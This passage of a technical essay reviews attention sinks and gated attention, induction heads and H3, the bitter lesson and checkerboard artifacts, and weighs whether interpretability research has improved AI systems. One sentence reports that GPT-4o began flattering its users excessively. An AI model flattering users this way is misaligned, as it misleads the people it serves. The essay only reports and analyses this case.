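The fixes for growing logits work without any knowledge of what a head is for, whereas research on attention sinks comes closer to explaining what the network computes. An attention sink is a token, usually the first one in the text, that receives a large share of attention even though it has little to do with the content. The common explanation is that the softmax makes attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. For instance, a head that matches closing brackets with opening ones has nothing to match in a sentence without brackets.

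Attention sinks often appear together with massive activations, a few activations that are far larger than the rest. These can cause rounding errors, because large models usually train with numbers that have only two or three significant digits. In the common BF16 format, the next number after 1,000 is 1,004, so adding 1 to 1,000 still gives 1,000.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba tested a way for heads to contribute nothing. The idea is to multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version:

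gated output = sigmoid(x · w) × head output

Here x is the token's list of numbers and w is a set of learned weights for that head. If x · w is −3, the gate is 0.05 and the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the most effective gate. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar drop in a related design, from 47% to 4%, and a fall in the largest activations from over 1,000 to under 90.

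The Qwen team compared several gates, which makes the evidence more informative than a single before-and-after test:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| After attention, separate for each head | Much lower | Lower |
| Shared by all heads | Not reduced | Lower |
| On the values, before the weighted average | Not reduced | Lower |

Sinks can therefore persist without massive activations, although many researchers had treated the two as one problem. Both became worse again when the team made the gate depend less on the input or made it close less often. This fits the idea that attention heads need a way to switch off for particular tokens.

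Gates also made training more stable, but the reason is less certain. The Qwen team suggested that smaller activations reduce rounding errors, noting in support that normalizing the outputs of the layers where the massive activations arise also improves stability. *Gated Sparse Attention* adds that a gate limits the size of the gradient by multiplying it by a number below 1. A fixed multiplier of 0.5 would do the same, so this effect cannot explain why gates have to respond to the input.

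*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* argues, more specifically, that when many tokens put most of their attention weight on the same sink, they receive nearly the same value, which pushes their representations in a common direction. Gates weaken this effect on the forward pass and reduce the gradient that flows back through the sink.

Massive activations can have other causes. *Motif 3* traces those in its model to a modified residual connection that scales each block's contribution by a learned factor between 0 and 2. Factors above 1 can amplify the signal repeatedly from block to block, much like the doubling that Zhang and colleagues had calculated. After seeing large outliers build up, the developers gradually lowered the upper limit from 2 to 1 during training.

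Gated attention spread quickly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the reduction of attention sinks among the reasons for using it throughout the pre-training of a 688-billion-parameter Korean model. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, 24 of the 93 layers in that 2.8-trillion-parameter model use gated attention. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that Kimi K3's successor of November 2026 replaced those layers with a sparse form of attention but kept the gates. This adoption shows that developers trust the method, but it is weak evidence of how much the gates help, because the developers changed many other things in these models.

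### What each fix rested on

| Fix | What researchers measured | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Drift in the inputs to units | Yes, for speed and accuracy |
| Fixup | Nothing, since the rule comes from a derivation | Yes, against batch normalization |
| Query-key normalization | Size of attention logits | Yes, in large and small models |
| QK-Clip | Largest logit in each head | Small models only, mainly to check for harm |
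| Gated attention | Attention on the first token, size of activations | Yes, between several kinds of gate |

Batch normalization, query-key normalization and QK-Clip are based on summary statistics. Gated attention is the only fix in the table that comes with an explanation of what a head is doing, and even its measurements include simple statistics. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) counts the study of attention sinks and outlier values among the analyses that led to fundamental improvements, but concedes that such work may be ad hoc. The Qwen team's comparison shows that gates reduce sinks, but it doesn't show that the team tried gates because of sinks. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, a later paper, does state that it introduced gates to reduce attention sinks.

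Whether a large logit is a fault also depends on what the head does. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training an existing language model further, with another copy of it as the teacher. The researchers measured the largest logit of every head on 24 prompts. About 27 heads exceeded 100, the threshold used for Kimi K2, but these were attention-sink heads whose logits are large by design. The logits did not grow during training, so QK-Clip was unnecessary.

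Clipping made the results worse in this setting. The training method relies on the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and clipping only the student's distorts that difference. Scaling the teacher's weights by the same factor removed the distortion.

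## What researchers argue these cases show about understanding and progress

Researchers cite several of these cases when they debate the value of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Some argue that it has already improved AI systems and will speed up progress further as its tools get better. Others argue that it has added almost nothing to the strongest models. The dispute matters most to people who work on AI safety, many of whom want to use interpretability to find dangerous behaviour. Some of them worry that published findings will also help developers build more powerful systems.

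### Interpretability as a debugging tool

Potts puts Zeiler and Fergus first in his list of clear cases where interpretability led to improvements. He writes that they developed a new way of looking inside a network and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. This is accurate, but more than half of their gain over a single AlexNet came from widening layers and averaging several networks. His more recent examples include two language model designs, H3 and BASED, which he traces to the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism inside transformers.

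Potts also claims, much more broadly, that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal analysis as interpretability, even when researchers mix it with intuition and trial and error. This makes the claim hard to refute, and he does not apply the definition consistently. He notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people found the causes through free-form analysis, which should count as a success for interpretability under his definition. Yet he treats this as a case where interpretability did not help, because as far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations.

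Safety researchers discussed the same question in 2023. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares (2023) asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI and suggested working out how existing systems function instead. One commenter objected that nobody can cleanly separate the two activities, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. The commenter also thought it absurd that people build complex networks without the diagnostic tools that are normal in fields like computer graphics.

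A respondent asked for one example of a substantial advance in the state of the art that such research had decisively influenced, and said there were practically none so far. The respondent also proposed testing individual methods by measuring general performance and safety separately to see which of them each method improves.

The debugging argument fits the recent work on attention well. Developers saw attention logits growing, changed the network or the optimizer's updates, and kept training stable. They tracked only one number per head, though, and did not need to know what any head computed. For interpretability in a stricter sense, the argument was still mostly a prediction in early 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, most of them from the field, acknowledged that developers generally still trained and debugged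 AI systems without relying on understanding how they worked internally.

Someone answered the request for an example with Hyena, a language model design, but added that it had yet to live up to its promise. Hyena built on H3, which had already worried some safety researchers and helped start a debate about whether to publish interpretability findings at all.

### From induction heads to H3

Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Quill" and later the word "Marta" again. A transformer can predict "Quill" with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information from each token to the next, so "Quill" carries the information that "Marta" came before it. At the second "Marta", the other head, called an induction head, attends to "Quill" because it followed "Marta" earlier, and makes it more likely as the next token. The induction head works even on random tokens that the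 model has never seen together, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. They measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the ability improved suddenly early in training, just when induction heads appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match.

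In small models, they also switched the heads off, and in-context learning fell sharply. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

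Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this research to improve a rival to attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. A state space model instead reads the text in order and updates a memory of fixed size:

new memory = A × old memory + B × current input

output = C × new memory + D × current input

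Here A, B, C and D are matrices of numbers that the model can learn. The work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but these models were worse at language than transformers. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave two-layer models two small tasks. In the induction head task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "k 7 m 4 p 9", then "m", and has to answer "4". The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

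| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes three signals from its input, Q, K and V, which play roughly the roles of queries, keys and values, and combines them like this:

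output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

The short memory shifts its contents by one place at each step, so it still holds the previous token when the next one arrives. In the example, when the layer reads "4", the short memory holds "m", and the inner multiplication lets "4" into the long memory. When "m" appears again, the outer multiplication lets "4" out. An induction head does much the same job by searching back through the text.

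Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
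| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, so its design clearly helped. But the version that beat the transformer contained two attention layers, and the older Gated State Spaces did almost as well with the same addition. H3's perplexity was 3.0 lower than that of Gated State Spaces without attention, but only 0.2 lower with it. The two attention layers could presumably do the recalling and comparing themselves.

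Interpretability research gave Fu and colleagues a reason to care about these two abilities, which I would call a real but indirect contribution. They cited the argument that tasks like these account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, although they credited associative recall to a separate source. They found the fault in state space models by testing behaviour, without looking at any activations, and loosely based the layer's form on linear attention, an existing version of attention that needs less compute.

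### Whether the bitter lesson applies

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, thought that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. He wrote in 2023 that authors had credited interpretability with improvements before, but that as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as networks grew. He saw this as an instance of the "bitter lesson", and thought almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks fails for the same reason.

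*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to build in their own knowledge of a problem instead, which helps at first but later stops helping and can even hold back progress. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

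Chan's factual claim is too strong for ZFNet, which led to the best published result on its dataset at the time. His point about growth is better supported. Residual networks kept ZFNet's first-layer filter size and stride, but they did so for speed, and vision transformers later used neither.

The bitter lesson fits some of these cases much better than others. Sutton argued against building in human knowledge about the content of a problem, such as how objects or space work. Xavier and He initialization contain no such knowledge. They set the variance of the weights from the number of connections and the activation function, using the same formula for photographs, speech or text. He initialization also made it possible to train a 30-layer network that had not learned at all with Xavier initialization. Making larger networks trainable helps researchers use more computation, which is what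 Sutton recommended.

Evidence from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, suggests the same conclusion. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* reports that general methods for stabilizing gradient-based training helped far more than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning, and presents this as consistent with the bitter lesson.

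Sutton's argument applies more strongly to ZFNet's first layer, because its designers chose the filter size and stride by hand to suit a particular kind of image. H3 falls in between. Its designers built in two abilities they thought language needs, but those abilities, remembering and comparing, are very general, and the aim was to process long texts with less computation. Researchers also kept developing the approach, and Sharkey and colleagues list state space models, including a later one that Dao co-authored, among the successful alternatives to transformers.

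Potts responds to the bitter lesson by citing positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the text a transformer processes. Early transformers used absolute encodings, with a separate code for each position. Researchers studied where these failed and developed schemes that work for much longer texts. He argues that making the old scheme bigger would not have been enough, and that the new ones do not rely on assumptions about human knowledge.

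The discussion of Chan's comment produced a list of exceptions to the bitter lesson, including better positional encodings, attention, residual connections and layer normalization. So the two sides agree that some changes in architecture last, but they disagree about whether interpretability deserves the credit. The list gives only modest support to the claim that it does. Kaiming He and colleagues got the idea for residual connections from a thought experiment about copied layers, after measurements had only ruled out vanishing gradients. Potts himself says interpretability guided the work on positional encodings only "in a broad sense".

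### Olah's comparison with trial and error

Chris Olah, a co-author of the induction head study, raised a more practical objection in 2019. He argued that researchers who design networks by understanding them have to compete with people who try many changes, and with neural architecture search, in which a program tries changes automatically. He thought the approach based on understanding was still far behind.

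His example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. A designer who wanted the network to handle curvature better might therefore add neurons there. But someone else could get much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. The 2013 ImageNet contest fits this fairly well. Howard kept AlexNet's convolutional layers, changed how he cropped and combined images, and finished almost level with Zeiler and Fergus.

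Olah also explained why understanding might eventually prove more useful than trial and error. Researchers learn little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the loss went up or down. If they knew what changed inside the network, they could learn far more and would need fewer experiments. When he asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He expected the field to grow much faster once it made that possible, but it would then also start to speed up AI development.

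Chan and a colleague argued in 2023 that the lack of improvements so far may only mean that interpretability is too far behind the best models to be useful. In that case, the past record is a poor guide to what better tools would do.

### The checkerboard patterns

Olah's best candidate for a success was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, which he co-wrote. Around 2016, many image-generating networks left a faint checkerboard pattern in their output, most visible in areas of strong colour. These networks start from a small, coarse grid of numbers and enlarge it step by step. As in a deconvnet, each step writes overlapping copies of a filter onto the larger grid, and the copies cover it unevenly when the filter size is not a multiple of the stride.

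With filters 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the pixels along a line receive one copy and two copies in turn. In two dimensions these counts multiply:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Some pixels therefore receive four times as many copies as others. With filters 4 pixels wide, every pixel receives four copies. A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the unevenness, but this is difficult in practice. Even filters of a suitable size often learn weights that produce a milder version of the pattern.

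Odena, Dumoulin and Olah therefore separated the two jobs. Their network first enlarged the grid by repeating each value, then applied an ordinary convolution with a stride of 1, and the pattern disappeared. The pattern repeated every 2 pixels when they used the old method only in the last layer, and also every 4 when they used it in the last two. It appeared even in untrained networks with random weights, so the training method could not be the cause.

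This is unusually good evidence for a diagnosis, because the arithmetic predicts the spacing of the pattern and changing one operation removes it. Zeiler and Fergus had no comparable test for aliasing, since they changed the filter size and stride together.

The checkerboard artifacts case is weaker evidence that looking inside networks helps fix training. The pattern was visible in the finished images and could be explained by counting overlaps, which does not require activations from a trained network. Researchers sharpening low-resolution images had already used similar ways of enlarging them, so others might well have found the same fix. Olah remarked that the success was less about a better benchmark score than about getting a network to do what people intended.

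### Does Xavier initialization count as interpretability?

Glorot and Bengio's work fits Potts's definition because they analysed how networks behave during training and used the results to improve them. The commenter who compared interpretability tools to debugging tools could also count this work as an example, since plots of activations and gradients are standard diagnostics.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network more narrowly, as knowing the mechanisms behind its decisions well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, such as a better design. The variance calculation behind Xavier initialization does not meet this definition because it describes a network with random weights, which has not learned any mechanisms yet.

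In the 2019 discussion, another researcher separated understanding a particular trained network from understanding why an architecture or training method works well. Olah replied that many people expect the first to lead to the second. Only some of the cases can test that expectation:

| Case | What researchers analysed | Did they study what a trained network had learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier initialization | Size of activations and gradients | No |
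| ZFNet | AlexNet's filters and feature maps | Yes |
| Checkerboard patterns | Overlap between copies of a filter | No |
| H3 | Attention heads that continue repeated patterns | Yes, in transformers |

Glorot and Bengio measured networks during training but did not investigate what any unit had come to represent. Xavier initialization is therefore good evidence that measuring networks can be useful, but almost no evidence about whether decoding what they have learned is useful. ZFNet and H3 are direct evidence on that question. Both new designs helped, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from what researchers had seen inside a network.

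### Lasting is not the same as necessary

Chan judged improvements by whether they survived as networks grew. That is a sensible way to decide whether to adopt a change, but a change can survive even if finding it didn't require looking inside a network. For example, PyTorch's residual networks still use He initialization, but several people found its factor of √2 independently within a few months, some by derivation and one by simulation.

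A method can also matter a great deal and then fall out of use. Unsupervised pre-training made deep networks practical in 2006, but within about five years some of the best networks no longer used it. A count of only the methods used in today's largest models would miss it. Xavier initialization might also look minor in a network where normalization corrects the scale of the signals.

Showing a decisive influence, as the commenter asked, is harder than showing survival because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, Simonyan and Zisserman had already trained the VGG networks with borrowed weights before they found that Xavier initialization made borrowing unnecessary. The better initialization saved them a step, but the networks could be trained without it.
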